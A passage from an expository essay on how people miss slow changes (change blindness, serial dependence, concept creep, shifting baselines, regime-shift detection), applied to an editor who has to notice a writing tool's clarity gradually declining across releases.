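| *Multi-User Redirected Walking* | 0.86–1.26 | 0.8–1.49 | 7.5 m |
| *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques*, citing Steinicke and colleagues | 0.78–1.22 | 0.59–1.10 | 16 m |

The first row comes from *Multi-User Redirected Walking in Separate Physical Spaces for Online VR Scenarios* (2022) and the second from *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (2025). Some of the disagreement may come from notation. *On Rotation Gains Within and Beyond Perceptual Limitations for Seated VR* (2022) cites a rotation range of 0.64 to 1.24. Dividing real rotation by virtual rotation, instead of the reverse, turns 0.8 to 1.49 into 0.67 to 1.25, which is almost the same range.

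Other factors probably do affect what people notice. People are less sensitive to altered rotation when they turn slowly, and the range widens to 0.28–1.2 when they have only sounds to guide them. A wider field of view also increased the acceptable range in one comparison. People with greater sensory sensitivity were more likely to detect a curved path. Brightness seems to matter less. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (2025) reports no significant difference between dim and well-lit displays.

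A turn too gradual to notice can add up to a large angle. On a circle with a radius of 16 m, a person turns by about 3.6° with every meter, so she faces the opposite way after 50 m and is back where she started after 100 m. The total angle has no limit because she cannot see the real room and has no fixed direction to compare with her own. She could discover the error at once by lifting the headset. However, thresholds are averages, so some users will notice a curve that others miss, and a long walk gives each of them more chances to notice.

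### From minutes to months

Whether extent or rate matters depends largely on what the observer can use as a reference. A person can feel that a room is too warm however slowly it warmed, but someone wearing a headset has no cue inside it to which way she faces in the real room. Adaptation lets a drift go further unnoticed because the observer changes along with the stimulus. Distraction can have the same effect, as it did with Shikakura's office tasks, though the other lighting experiments show that it doesn't always.

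Memory matters more as a change gets slower. In an experiment that Elliott and Hu describe, Akashi and colleagues (2004) showed people a light level of 500 lux, covered their eyes and then showed them a new level. People could detect a 20% reduction after a gap of 3 seconds, but needed a 30% reduction after 100 seconds.

The laboratory ramps lasted from seconds to several hours, and a year is about 1,500 times as long as the six-hour temperature experiment. Participants also stayed in one place, while an overseer goes home, sleeps and returns to a system that has changed while she was away. The 20% figure for lighting therefore can't be used to estimate how much clarity an editor could lose over a year without noticing. Under an extent rule, where people notice a drift once it reaches a certain size, she would notice only if she still remembered the starting point a year later, and no lighting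 experiment here tested a memory older than a day.

A calibrated meter and a recorded starting level can reveal a slow drift in light. An alarm attached to the meter should respond to the total departure from the starting level, because a slow enough drift would never set off an alarm that responds only to the speed of change.

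## Change blindness with and without an interruption

A recorded starting level helps an overseer only if somebody consults it. Otherwise she has to notice the change herself, and people can miss large changes even while searching for them. Psychologists call this change blindness. In its classic form, the change coincides with a brief interruption to the view, such as a blank screen, a blink or a cut in a film. In slow change blindness, people miss a gradual change even though nothing interrupts their view.

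The editor's situation resembles both forms of change blindness, because a week away from the writing tool is a long interruption and each release changes the output only a little.

### The flicker method

For *To See or Not to See* (1997), Rensink, O'Regan and Clark prepared 48 pairs of photographs. In each pair, one object changed color, moved or disappeared. The screen showed the original for 240 milliseconds and then a gray blank for 80 milliseconds, repeated both, and then did the same with the altered version. The cycle repeated until the viewer pressed a key and described the change, or until a minute had passed. Viewers knew what types of change to expect.

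Five other people had described each scene beforehand. The team classed an object as of central interest if at least three of the five mentioned it, and of marginal interest if none did.

| What viewers saw | Alternations needed, on average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a marginal object, with blanks | 17.1 | 10.9 s |
| Change to a central object, with blanks | 7.3 | 4.7 s |
| Either kind of change, without blanks | 1.4 | 0.9 s |

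Viewers needed more than 80 alternations to find some changes. They were slower to find changes to marginal objects. Size does not explain this, because those changes were on average more than 20% larger in area.

A flash of the whole screen produces motion signals everywhere, so the signal from the change no longer draws attention to it, and the viewer has to search one object at a time. A disruption can have this effect without hiding the change. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) describes experiments in which small shapes appeared elsewhere in the picture as it changed, like mud hitting a windshield. Viewers still had trouble finding the change, although they needed fewer alternations than they did with a blank.

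More time to look made little difference. Viewers were not significantly faster at finding the changes when each version stayed on the screen for an unbroken 560 milliseconds. *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 2000) reports a second set of experiments, in which viewers had eight seconds to memorize as much of the original as they could before the flicker began. These viewers found the changes no sooner.

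Viewers in the 1997 experiments found the change much faster when a word or two on the screen named the part of the scene that would change. When these hints were always correct, viewers found changes to marginal objects about as quickly as changes to central ones, so the flicker had not made the objects hard to see.

### A replaced conversation partner

People rarely look at photographs on a flickering screen, so Simons and Levin (1998), in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, tested the same idea on a university campus. An experimenter with a map asked a pedestrian for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them. Behind the door, the experimenter swapped places with one of the carriers, who then continued the conversation. The two men wore different clothes, had clearly different voices and differed in height by about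 5 cm.

Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians reported the swap. All seven were students of about the experimenters' age, and those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look closely at individuals from their own social group but see outsiders mainly as members of a category. They repeated the experiment dressed as construction workers and approached only students, and 4 of 12 noticed. One who didn't said she had simply seen a construction worker. The samples are small, but her remark suggests how someone can attend to a person and still not store the details that would reveal a swap. Simons and Ambinder (2005) conclude that attention may be necessary for detecting a change but may not be sufficient.

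Change blindness differs from inattentional blindness, in which a person fails to notice an object in view, such as the gorilla among the basketball players. A pedestrian who misses the swap sees the second man and talks to him, but fails to notice that he differs from the first. Expecting a change doesn't eliminate change blindness, as the flicker experiments show, whereas inattentional blindness depends on people not suspecting that the extra object matters.

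### Changes in full view

Researchers had assumed that people would readily notice a large change if nothing interrupted their view. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer tested this with photographs in which an object appeared or disappeared, and others in which an object or region changed color. One group saw the original dissolve smoothly into the altered version over 12 seconds. A second group saw the original for 11.25 seconds, a blank for 0.25 seconds and then the altered version. Everyone then clicked where they thought the change had occurred.

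A third group saw only one version of each picture and clicked on whatever they thought the researchers would change. Their score shows how often a person could be right without seeing a change. To check that the changes were large enough to see, the researchers showed nine other people the two versions one right after the other, with no blank between them.

| Change | Instant | Gradual | Interrupted | Guessing |
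|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Color | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

The difference between gradual and interrupted changes was not statistically significant for objects, and for colors it was only just significant (p = 0.049, with 12 people in each group). Gradual changes were therefore at least roughly as hard to find as interrupted ones, even though viewers were searching for them the whole time.

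Objects may have been easier to find in the gradual condition because a half-faded chimney is transparent, which looks wrong in a photograph, while a half-changed color looks normal. The size of a change seems to have mattered little, since Simons and colleagues found no significant correlation between its area and how often people detected it.

Lucky guesses probably inflated the scores. If everyone who missed a change guessed as well as the third group, people detected about 57% of gradual object changes and 49% of interrupted ones, but about 14% of gradual color changes and 26% of interrupted ones. These figures are rough because the correction relies on the same assumption as high-threshold theory.

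People can also miss gradual changes in things they care about. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* cites an experiment in which a face in a realistic scene changed emotional expression. Only 15% of observers noticed the gradual change on a single trial, about a third of the rate for a change with an interruption. Observers were still better at noticing changes in faces than color changes in other objects.

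In the same paper's largest experiment, 923 people each watched a 20-second cartoon video in which a large central area, such as a car or a floor, changed color over 16 seconds. Only 12% noticed, although they reported 44% of the one-second changes the researchers had added elsewhere in the scene. People could tell the colors apart. In three of the videos, nobody noticed yellow turning to orange over 16 seconds, but nearly 80% of a new group noticed when the same change took one second.

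After the team removed the quick changes, 58 new viewers still reported only 4 of 174 slow changes. This suggests that the earlier viewers did not miss the slow change merely because the quick ones distracted them, which would have been inattentional blindness.

### Following a change without noticing it

Some people adjust to a change they never report. Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans (2010), in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes*, describe an earlier experiment by Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) in which a scene rotated one degree at a time, with a blank between views. Half of the participants remained unaware of the change up to a rotation of 48 degrees. But when the original view returned after 20 or 30 degrees of unnoticed rotation, most participants clearly saw a change. Their memory had apparently changed along with the scene, because the original view should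 have looked familiar if they had still been comparing each view with a fixed memory of it.

This experiment resembles the editor's position more than the others do, because small steps alternate with gaps. It also adds to the case for preserving the original.

Berberian and colleagues looked for the same effect in people's actions. Students saw a pattern of 12 dots for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory with a mouse, 16 times. For one group of 15, the pattern turned by 2 degrees between trials, 30 degrees in total, although the researchers had said it would stay the same. Eleven of them reported no change. Yet the group's copies turned by 23 degrees on average, compared with less than 1 degree in a group whose pattern did stay the same. When the researchers later presented the 30-degree difference in one step, everyone noticed.

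A student who simply copied what she had just seen, without comparing one trial with another, would also produce rotating copies, so the copies do not prove that the students had detected the change unconsciously. But earlier patterns seemed to interfere with later ones. Once performance had leveled off, copies of the rotating pattern were off by about 2 cm, compared with 1.1 cm for the fixed pattern, even though this measure ignores errors of rotation. An editor could adapt similarly, writing her own corrections in the tool's increasingly vague style without noticing that the style had changed.

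### What memory keeps

Rensink and colleagues proposed in 1997 that a new scene overwrites the viewer's memory of every unattended part of the old one, leaving nothing to compare. In their later experiments, an eight-second preview did not help viewers. This fits the proposal, because extra study time cannot help if the next image replaces what the viewer stored.

In some later experiments, people missed the change even though they retained information about both the old and the new scene. They may have missed it because they never compared the two memories.

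These results came from sudden changes with an interruption. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) tested what people remember after a gradual change, using the same kind of cartoon video. As soon as the video ended, a cover hid the scene. Some participants saw a plain gray cover, which leaves very short-lived visual memories intact, and others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts those memories. The scene then returned, and participants said whether the large colored area looked the same as it had just before the cover appeared.

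In the second experiment, 417 participants each watched one video and then described any changes they had noticed. The researchers classed 96.6% of them as blind to the slow change. Of the other 14, seven described the change and seven gave ambiguous answers.

After the gray cover, participants were more likely to accept the final color than the starting color, so they had a fairly precise memory of what they had just seen. After the cartoon cover, they accepted both about equally often but were less likely to accept an unrelated color. In a third experiment, the area in the videos never changed color. After the cartoon cover, participants accepted a similar color they had never seen about as often as the true one, so their memory was too coarse to distinguish similar colors.

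Frey and colleagues conclude that people may miss a slow change even if they compare their memories. The precise memory fades or updates before the change has gone far, and the lasting one is not enough to tell the beginning from the end. However, part of the evidence is shaky, because the first experiment found a significant difference in how the two covers affected people's answers and the second did not.

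The team also makes a prediction that would help decide between the two explanations. If coarse memory is the problem, people should notice a slow change between colors that even a coarse memory can tell apart. The earlier cartoon videos partly test this. About three-quarters of viewers missed slow changes from blue to yellow, although people in the memory experiments who had watched yellow turn to orange tended to reject blue or purple. This suggests that a failure to compare also plays a part, at least when the change is large.

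A saved page helps under any of these explanations, because it replaces the memory and prompts the comparison.

### Eyes in the wrong place and noise everywhere else

Some researchers think that change blindness has less to do with memory or attention than with the poor quality of vision away from the center of gaze. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, points out that a changing object usually lies in the periphery, where clutter makes it hard to identify. She and her colleagues sorted flicker changes by how long people took to find them, then showed the changes to observers who knew exactly what would change. These observers had to look closer to the object to see the changes that had taken longer to find. A viewer searching for such a change must therefore keep moving her eyes until they land near it.

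Peripheral vision can't explain every case. The pedestrians often made eye contact with the second experimenter and still missed the swap. In one version of the cartoon experiments, the researchers asked 50 viewers to look at the center of the picture, on or near the colored area, at the start and end of every video. They reported only one slow change among the five videos each person watched. Rosenholtz herself argues for a second limit, on how complex a decision the visual system can make at once.

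In *Attention in crisis*, George and Flombaum (2026) describe another source of difficulty. They used a computer model that pools visual features over regions that grow with distance from the center of gaze. Because pooling blurs the details, parts of the picture that stay the same can also seem to change from one flicker to the next. They call this "change noise". The size of the real change in the model did not predict how long people took to find it, but a measure that included the false changes in the rest of the picture correlated strongly with search times. The abstract of this conference poster gives no figure for that correlation.

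The editor faces similar noise, because a loss of clarity has to stand out among the harmless differences between one release and the next.

### Listening for a named change

People miss gradual changes in sounds too, an effect psychologists call change deafness. In a 2015 experiment, 80 people listened online to a story of just over 100 seconds while the pitch of the narrator's voice slowly rose or fell by three semitones. That is about 19% in frequency, about eighteen times the average threshold of 1.05% for pure tones, though a voice reading a story is harder to judge than a tone. The listeners were asked to count the narrator's breaths. Afterwards, 47.5% failed to report any change in the voice.

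Counting breaths was not the reason. In the next experiment, 80 people just listened to the story, and another 80 listened after the researchers asked them to judge whether the pitch changed.

| Instruction | Noticed a change | Noticed it and gave the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Just listen | 54% | 40% |
| Listen for a change in pitch | 84% | 79% |

No group heard a voice whose pitch stayed the same, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a change that never happened. The instruction could have just made people more willing to say "yes". Judging by the last column, though, most of the improvement was probably real. If the additional people who said "yes" had been guessing, about half of them should have chosen the wrong direction, but only 4 of the 67 people in the second group who reported a change did so.

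The pitch change was easy to hear when people could compare the starting and ending pitches directly. A further 80 listeners heard the story's first and last sentences one second apart and judged whether the pitch was the same. They were right 95% of the time, with a d′ of 3.2. People who did not know what to listen for were more likely to notice a larger change. With a synthetic voice, half of the listeners noticed a change of four semitones and 72.5% noticed one of six, which is half an octave.

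Naming the dimension that might change can therefore restore much of people's ability to detect the change. A general warning seems to help less. Viewers of the cartoon videos knew that features of the picture might change and still missed most of the slow color changes. Naming the dimension isn't always enough, either. Viewers in the dissolve experiment knew that an object would appear or disappear, but they missed about 36% of the gradual changes because they didn't know where to look. Listeners to the story had only one voice to attend to. The flicker experiments, in which the hint named an object, suggest that knowing the place also helps.

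Applying this finding to the editor's release form would take almost no effort. The form could include a question about whether a reader can tell what each pronoun refers to, in place of the one about whether the new version is acceptable. To write that question, someone would first have to suspect that clarity was at risk and know which features of a sentence it depends on.

### Confidence in noticing

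People rarely ask for help detecting changes because they expect to notice large ones anyway. Levin and colleagues (2000) called this overconfidence a metacognitive error, a mistake about one's own mental abilities. Berberian and colleagues call it "change blindness blindness".

After the last copy, each student picked the pattern she had seen from a set of five and rated her confidence from 0 to 3. The 11 students who had missed the rotation each chose a single pattern, although three of the five had appeared during the experiment. Some picked the first of those three, some the middle one and some the last. They were nearly as confident as the students whose pattern had never changed, with an average rating of 2.22 compared with 2.40.

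Overconfidence may also make people worse at detecting changes. Simons and colleagues suggest that viewers of a dissolve expect any visible change to catch their attention, so they don't try to memorize the picture, while viewers who know that a blank is coming realize they will have to remember what came before it. This would explain why people found more color changes with an interruption than without one, though the team calls the idea speculative. Partway through a pilot study, one participant realized that the changes weren't catching her attention, so she began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes until the end and then look for what was different.

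## How the standard of comparison moves with the change

The participant who closed her eyes was protecting her memory of the starting picture. An overseer can't do this because she has to keep looking at the system, and each look can change the standard she compares it to. If the editor's idea of normal clarity falls along with the clarity of the rewrites, the difference between the two can stay small no matter how far the rewrites decline.

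At least four processes can have this effect, over very different lengths of time.

| Process | What shifts | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory adaptation | The level that seems neutral | Seconds to minutes |
| Serial dependence | How the present looks, which moves toward the recent past | Roughly 10 to 30 seconds |
| Concept change | The boundary of a category such as "unclear" | A few hundred judgments |
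| Replacement of memories or people | What counts as normal | Years for memories, a job or career for people |

### Adaptation and serial dependence

Adaptation pushes perception away from what came before. After several seconds of looking at a sad face, people see the next faces as less sad, according to *Working Memory Maintenance Modulates Serial Dependence Effects of Perceived Emotional Expression*. This helps an observer notice a sudden change, because the new stimulus contrasts with the old one. But adaptation also changes what seems neutral, so someone whose eyes adapt as a lamp dims has trouble judging how dark the room has become.

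Serial dependence has the opposite effect and makes the present look more like the recent past. Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, showed people a 30-second film of a young face gradually aging. The final face then stayed on the screen for five seconds while they estimated its age. Their average estimate was 20.2 years, compared with 25.5 among people who saw only the final face. When the film ran from old to young, people judged the final face to be 18.4 years old instead of 13. Each person took part once and did not know in advance that they would be asked about age.

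Adaptation cannot explain these results, because it would have made the old face look even older. People were also not just giving middling answers. A face that people judged to be 20.5 years old on its own seemed 19.1 after a film that started with a younger face and 22.1 after one that started with an older face.

The pull persisted when 15 seconds passed between the film and the final face. It was weaker when the film moved from young to old in a few jumps, and it disappeared when the final face differed too much in age from the end of the film. Visual noise made it stronger. People's estimates moved 28% of the way back toward the start of the film without noise, and about 48% when noise increased during the film. *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* also found that people judge a face's age as closer to the previous face's age than it is, and that errors were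 largest when the image was most ambiguous.

Manassi and Whitney did not ask people whether they noticed the face changing. They took only one rating from each person, after the film ended, so their results don't show how the face looked to people while it was changing.

### Does serial dependence cause slow change blindness?

Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, addressed both gaps. Each participant watched a cartoon couch slowly change hue until the change stopped at a random moment within 40 seconds, then picked the couch's final color from a color wheel. Because the change stopped at a different point for each person, the combined answers show how the couch looked to participants throughout the change.

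Across 197 people, the color chosen for the couch lagged behind its true color by an average of 14 degrees of hue, and the error grew as the color changed further. Twelve people who did the task repeatedly in a laboratory, and so knew that the color would change, still tended to choose an earlier color across 1,924 trials.

In the next experiment, the couch stayed on the screen while people answered, and the team also asked them whether they had noticed a change. Another group saw the couch turn into a boat of the same color when the question appeared. Serial dependence is weaker between different objects, so the boat should have reduced the bias.

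| | Couch stays a couch | Couch becomes a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error toward the earlier color | 18.1 degrees | 5.6 degrees |
| Change in the chosen hue per degree of real change | 0.35 degrees | 0.84 degrees |
| Said they had noticed the color change | 22% | 53% |

Frey and Whitney conclude that serial dependence hides a slow change by making each moment look like the ones before it. They argue that people who were just repeating the starting color would have given it for the boat too. But a new object may prompt people to look again, while someone who believes the couch has stayed the same can answer from memory even with the couch in view. Among the 155 people who noticed no change to the couch, the chosen color did not depend reliably on how far the couch had changed, as would be expected if they were answering from memory.

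It is also unclear whether a small bias lets people notice the change or noticing the change leads them to report the new color correctly. The 53% may be inflated too, because some people may have been reporting that the couch turned into a boat. Frey and Whitney propose serial dependence as only one possible cause of slow change blindness. Their earlier conference poster, *Serial dependence as a mechanism involved in slow change blindness* (2024), offers some support for this explanation from a different task, in which people continuously compared two slowly changing stimuli and judged them to be more alike than they were.

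A pull that lasts less than a minute cannot carry over from one weekly release to the next. Within a single reading session, it could still make a vague passage seem clearer to the editor if it follows a clear one. Nobody has shown this for prose, though *Serial Dependence* reports that the pull also affects judgments of aesthetic value and occurs only between reasonably similar stimuli.

Corbett, Fischer and Whitney (2011), in *Facilitating Stable Representations*, asked people to estimate the number of dots in brief displays, some of which appeared again later. Estimates of the same display were more independent when more time separated them, so combining them was more informative. An editor who combines several judgments of one passage may therefore learn more by spacing them out.

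### Concepts that widen and narrow

The editor also needs a boundary between clear and unclear sentences, and that boundary can move even if every sentence looks the same to her as before. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing the same mixture did not change their answers.

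The shift also appeared when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they paid people to stay consistent, and when blue dots became rare abruptly. It extended to more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threatening. In another experiment, people played members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

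These results are the opposite of a slow loss of standards. If the engineers fixed most of the tool's unclear sentences, the editor might start objecting to sentences she used to accept and conclude that the tool had not improved. The reverse case, in which faults become more common, is the one that matters for drift. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. An editor might also start accepting borderline sentences as unclear ones become more common. The team did not run this version of the experiment with research proposals, so these studies do not show that people grow more tolerant of misconduct as it spreads.

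In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the direction of the shift depends on feedback. They analyzed data from 51 people who judged dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, but fewer when they were told after each dot whether they were right. Sensitivity (d′) stayed largely the same in both cases, so the criterion had moved. Experiments with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the concept when the feedback stopped.

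The team suggests that people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and say "yes" less. This would help explain why searchers who get feedback miss more targets when targets are rare. Feedback pushed the boundary in the other direction in this experiment, so it doesn't simply hold a boundary in place.

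Another explanation, range-frequency theory, is that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items. Suppose half of the dots are blue and a new dot lies midway between the purplest and the bluest. It is bluer than about 50% of the others. If only 6% are blue, the same dot is bluer than about 94% of them. If position (50%) and rank (94%) count equally, the dot's apparent blueness rises from 50% to 72%.

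Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that Levari later reduced or removed the effect by extending the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position. They also cite work in which judgments of women's body size shifted but judgments of men's did not, which is hard to explain if people respond only to the statistics of what they see. They trained a simple neural network on a changing mixture, and it favored the category that had become common, the opposite of the human effect. This is weak evidence against a general mechanism, because the network learned from correct labels and the effect also reverses in people who are given correct answers.

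The basic color result looks fairly solid. Lyu and colleagues replicated it, and *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that also did. *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on FORRT's site for organizing replications, nominates the original paper for a further test, ideally in a laboratory.

Range-frequency theory suggests that the editor could judge more consistently if each sample included some older, clearer pages. If the rewrites are becoming vaguer, those pages would keep a borderline sentence from ranking higher merely because the other sentences in the sample had got worse.

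### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Over years, people can also lose their sense of what used to be normal. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this using 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. They then estimated how the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years affected the number of weather tweets.

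Unusual cold in cold places prompted more tweets, but it no longer drew extra comment once a county had been unusually cold at that time of year for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat in hot, humid places became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits a baseline built from the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on two to four years earlier.

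People stopped talking about the unusual temperatures but did not become comfortable with them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention weather, and found that unusual heat and cold still made them more negative after five to ten years of exposure. They call this pattern a "boiling frog" effect, although the frog in the story does not react to the heat.

Tweets are an indirect measure of perception, because a person may notice that March is cold but no longer think it worth mentioning. The tweets also cover less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from relating them to each county's earlier weather rather than from following individuals as they got used to the weather. News coverage may also have influenced what people mentioned.

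The team applied this moving baseline to 40 simulations of the twenty-first century under high greenhouse gas emissions. Temperatures rose far above those of 1981–2010 but were only slightly above the moving baseline, and on average 26% of years were cooler than that baseline.

The findings on mood suggest a check that does not depend on the editor's sense of what is normal. She could record how often readers ask what a sentence means, since they may still struggle with vague sentences after she has stopped remarking on them.

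A baseline can also shift when the people who remember an earlier state leave. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. Moore and colleagues found that normalization happens much faster than generational turnover, so people's sense of normal can shift without anyone being replaced. On the editor's team, replacement could be quicker still, because a new editor may take over after only a few months, with no memory of the tool's earlier output.

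### A reference that follows the decline

A small model illustrates how a moving reference can hide a large loss. Its numbers are invented. Suppose quality falls by r points per period, and after each comparison the overseer's reference moves a fraction a of the way toward the latest quality. The gap G is the difference between her reference and the current quality when she compares them. Before the next comparison, the reference closes a fraction a of the gap and quality falls by another r:

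next G = (1 − a)G + r

The gap stops growing when the next gap equals the present one. Setting them equal gives aG = r, so the gap settles at G = r/a. If the reference starts level with quality, the gap after t periods is:

G(t) = (r/a) × [1 − (1 − a)^t]

Let r be 1 point and a be 0.2, and suppose the overseer notices a gap once it reaches 8 points.

| Periods | Quality lost, and gap from a fixed reference | Gap from the moving reference |
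|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 52 | 52 | 5.0 |

She notices the decline after eight periods if her reference is fixed. If it moves, the gap between her reference and the current quality levels off at 5 points, and she never notices, even after quality has fallen by 52 points. By then, her reference equals the quality five periods (1/a) earlier.

In this model, a moving reference makes detection depend on how fast quality falls rather than how far. The overseer notices a decline only if quality falls each period by more than a times her threshold, which here is 1.6 points. If quality fell by 2 points per period, the gap between it and the reference would pass her 8-point threshold in the eighth period, after a loss of 16 points. With a fixed reference, she would have noticed the same decline after four periods and a loss of 8 points.

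Turnover can hide a decline even if nobody's memory changes. Suppose quality falls by 1 point per period and a new editor takes over every six periods. Each editor remembers perfectly how the tool wrote just before she started. No editor sees a gap of more than 6 points, which is below the 8-point threshold. A page that each editor hands to the next would prevent this.

The word "never" is correct only if she cannot detect any difference below the threshold. If 8 points is her just noticeable difference, the standard model predicts that she would still be right in about 66% of two-way comparisons when the difference is 5 points.

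Nobody has measured *a* for an editor's sense of clarity, and real references need not move by a constant fraction. The model gives the latest period the most weight, but the baseline in the weather study gave the previous year none. Frey and Whitney took the growing error in the couch experiments as evidence against a fixed lag in perception. But the gap in the model also grows before it settles, and even an observer who always sees the color from 13 seconds earlier would show a growing error for the first 13 seconds. Longer changes would show more clearly whether the error levels off.

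### When the standard should move

Sometimes a standard should move. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who accepts speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, which makes sense because the shopper wants the best fruit available. But a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls, since the definition of assault is supposed to stay constant.

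In perception, too, relying on the recent past is often sensible. Frey and Whitney point out that couches rarely change color by themselves, so a small change in how a couch looks usually comes from the lighting. Manassi and Whitney (2024), in *Continuity fields enhance visual perception through positive serial dependence*, propose that serial dependence makes perception more stable, accurate and efficient. Serial dependence causes trouble mainly when an object that people assume is stable changes.

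The right baseline can also depend on the question. A farmer deciding what to plant this spring needs to know what recent springs were like, and the average from a century ago could mislead her. Someone asking whether the climate has changed needs the older average, because a recent baseline already includes much of the change.

An old reference would mislead the editor if the tool's purpose had changed. Suppose the tool used to write for the general public and now writes short notes for engineers, who prefer technical terms without explanations. Good rewrites might then look worse when compared with a saved page written for the public. If this one-time change opened a gap of 10 points in the model, the gap would stay at 10 with a fixed reference but fall to 6.4 by the third comparison with a moving one. But the moving reference would shrink the gap from a one-time loss of clarity just as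 quickly, because it adjusts to the size of a change, whatever its cause.

The editor can avoid both errors by replacing her saved page only when someone can say how readers' needs have changed, and not because the new output has become familiar. She should write down the reason for the replacement and keep the old page.

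## Finding a trend in noisy records

An old page gives the editor one earlier point for comparison. If readers also score a sample of every release for clarity, she has a series. Suppose the scores average 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4 points because some source texts are duller and some readers stricter than others. Clarity then starts to fall by half a point a week.

The difference between two successive scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2), so a weekly fall of half a point is hard to see. Each week's score is lower than the last about 54% of the time, so nearly half of the weeks seem to bring an improvement. After 26 weeks the loss is 13 points, and a score from that week would be lower than one from the start about 99% of the time.

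Waiting for more scores makes the editor more certain, but vaguer versions go out in the meantime. If she acts on the first bad score, she will often block a harmless release. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) describe the same trade-off for an investor watching for the end of a falling market. An investor who reacts too slowly misses the lowest prices, and one who reacts too quickly buys shares that are still losing value.

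### Neglecting the system behind the signal

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how people handle this trade-off. A computer drew red and blue balls, first from a mostly red urn. Before any draw, it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The screen showed the chance of a switch before each draw, from 2% to 20%, and the contents of the urns, which ranged from similar (60% and 40% red) to very different (90% and 10% red). After each of ten draws, 40 participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The researchers compared these estimates with the correct answers from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

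A blue ball is stronger evidence of a switch when switches are more common and the urns differ more. Massey and Wu predicted that people would respond mainly to the balls and too little to these background conditions, a bias they call system neglect. If so, people should underreact most in unstable settings with precise signals and overreact most in stable settings with noisy signals.

A model fitted to the estimates supported the prediction. Participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were only 10%. But they underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the most unstable and precise condition, the median estimate rose by about 12 percentage points after a blue ball when it should have risen by 23. In the most stable and noisy condition, it rose by 2 points when it should have risen by 6. The shortfall in points was larger in the first condition, but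 not as a proportion of the correct change.

Estimates near 0% or 100% can err in only one direction, which might have produced the pattern by itself. Massey and Wu therefore tested 32 students on sequences whose correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, and the pattern appeared again.

In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball. An ideal observer would start predicting blue as soon as a switch became more likely than not. On average, students first predicted blue when the chance that the switch had happened was 11% in the most stable and noisy condition and 90% in the most unstable and precise condition.

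Some of this gap comes from the task. In the second condition, one blue ball on the first draw raises the probability of a switch from 20% to about 69%, so even an ideal observer would often change her prediction, with the probability well above 50%. In the first condition, the probability is low most of the time, so a prediction of "blue" made carelessly or as an experiment usually counts as an overreaction. Overall, the students still changed their predictions too often, in 16.1% of cases compared with 11.3% for the ideal observer, and they were right 64% of the time compared with 69%.

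*Demand Forecasting Behavior* later reported the same pattern when people forecast from a series of numbers, with performance suffering more in stable settings. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* fitted the system-neglect model to each of 30 people and found that it described their over- and underreactions well.

The editor could therefore make either mistake. She may object to harmless releases if the tool rarely gets worse and a few hurried readers score it, or wait too long if it often gets worse and a careful panel scores it. But her situation differs from the experiment, in which the urn changed all at once and the screen displayed the odds of a change. Clarity declines gradually, and nobody can tell her how likely a decline is.

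### Detecting too many changes or too few

People also differ in how readily they infer a change. *Inference in Dynamic Environments* (Steyvers and Brown, 2008) describes an experiment in which people predicted which button on an 11-by-11 grid would light up next. The pattern behind the sequence changed from time to time. People whose predictions moved a moderate amount from one trial to the next did best, while those whose predictions moved very little or a lot made large errors.

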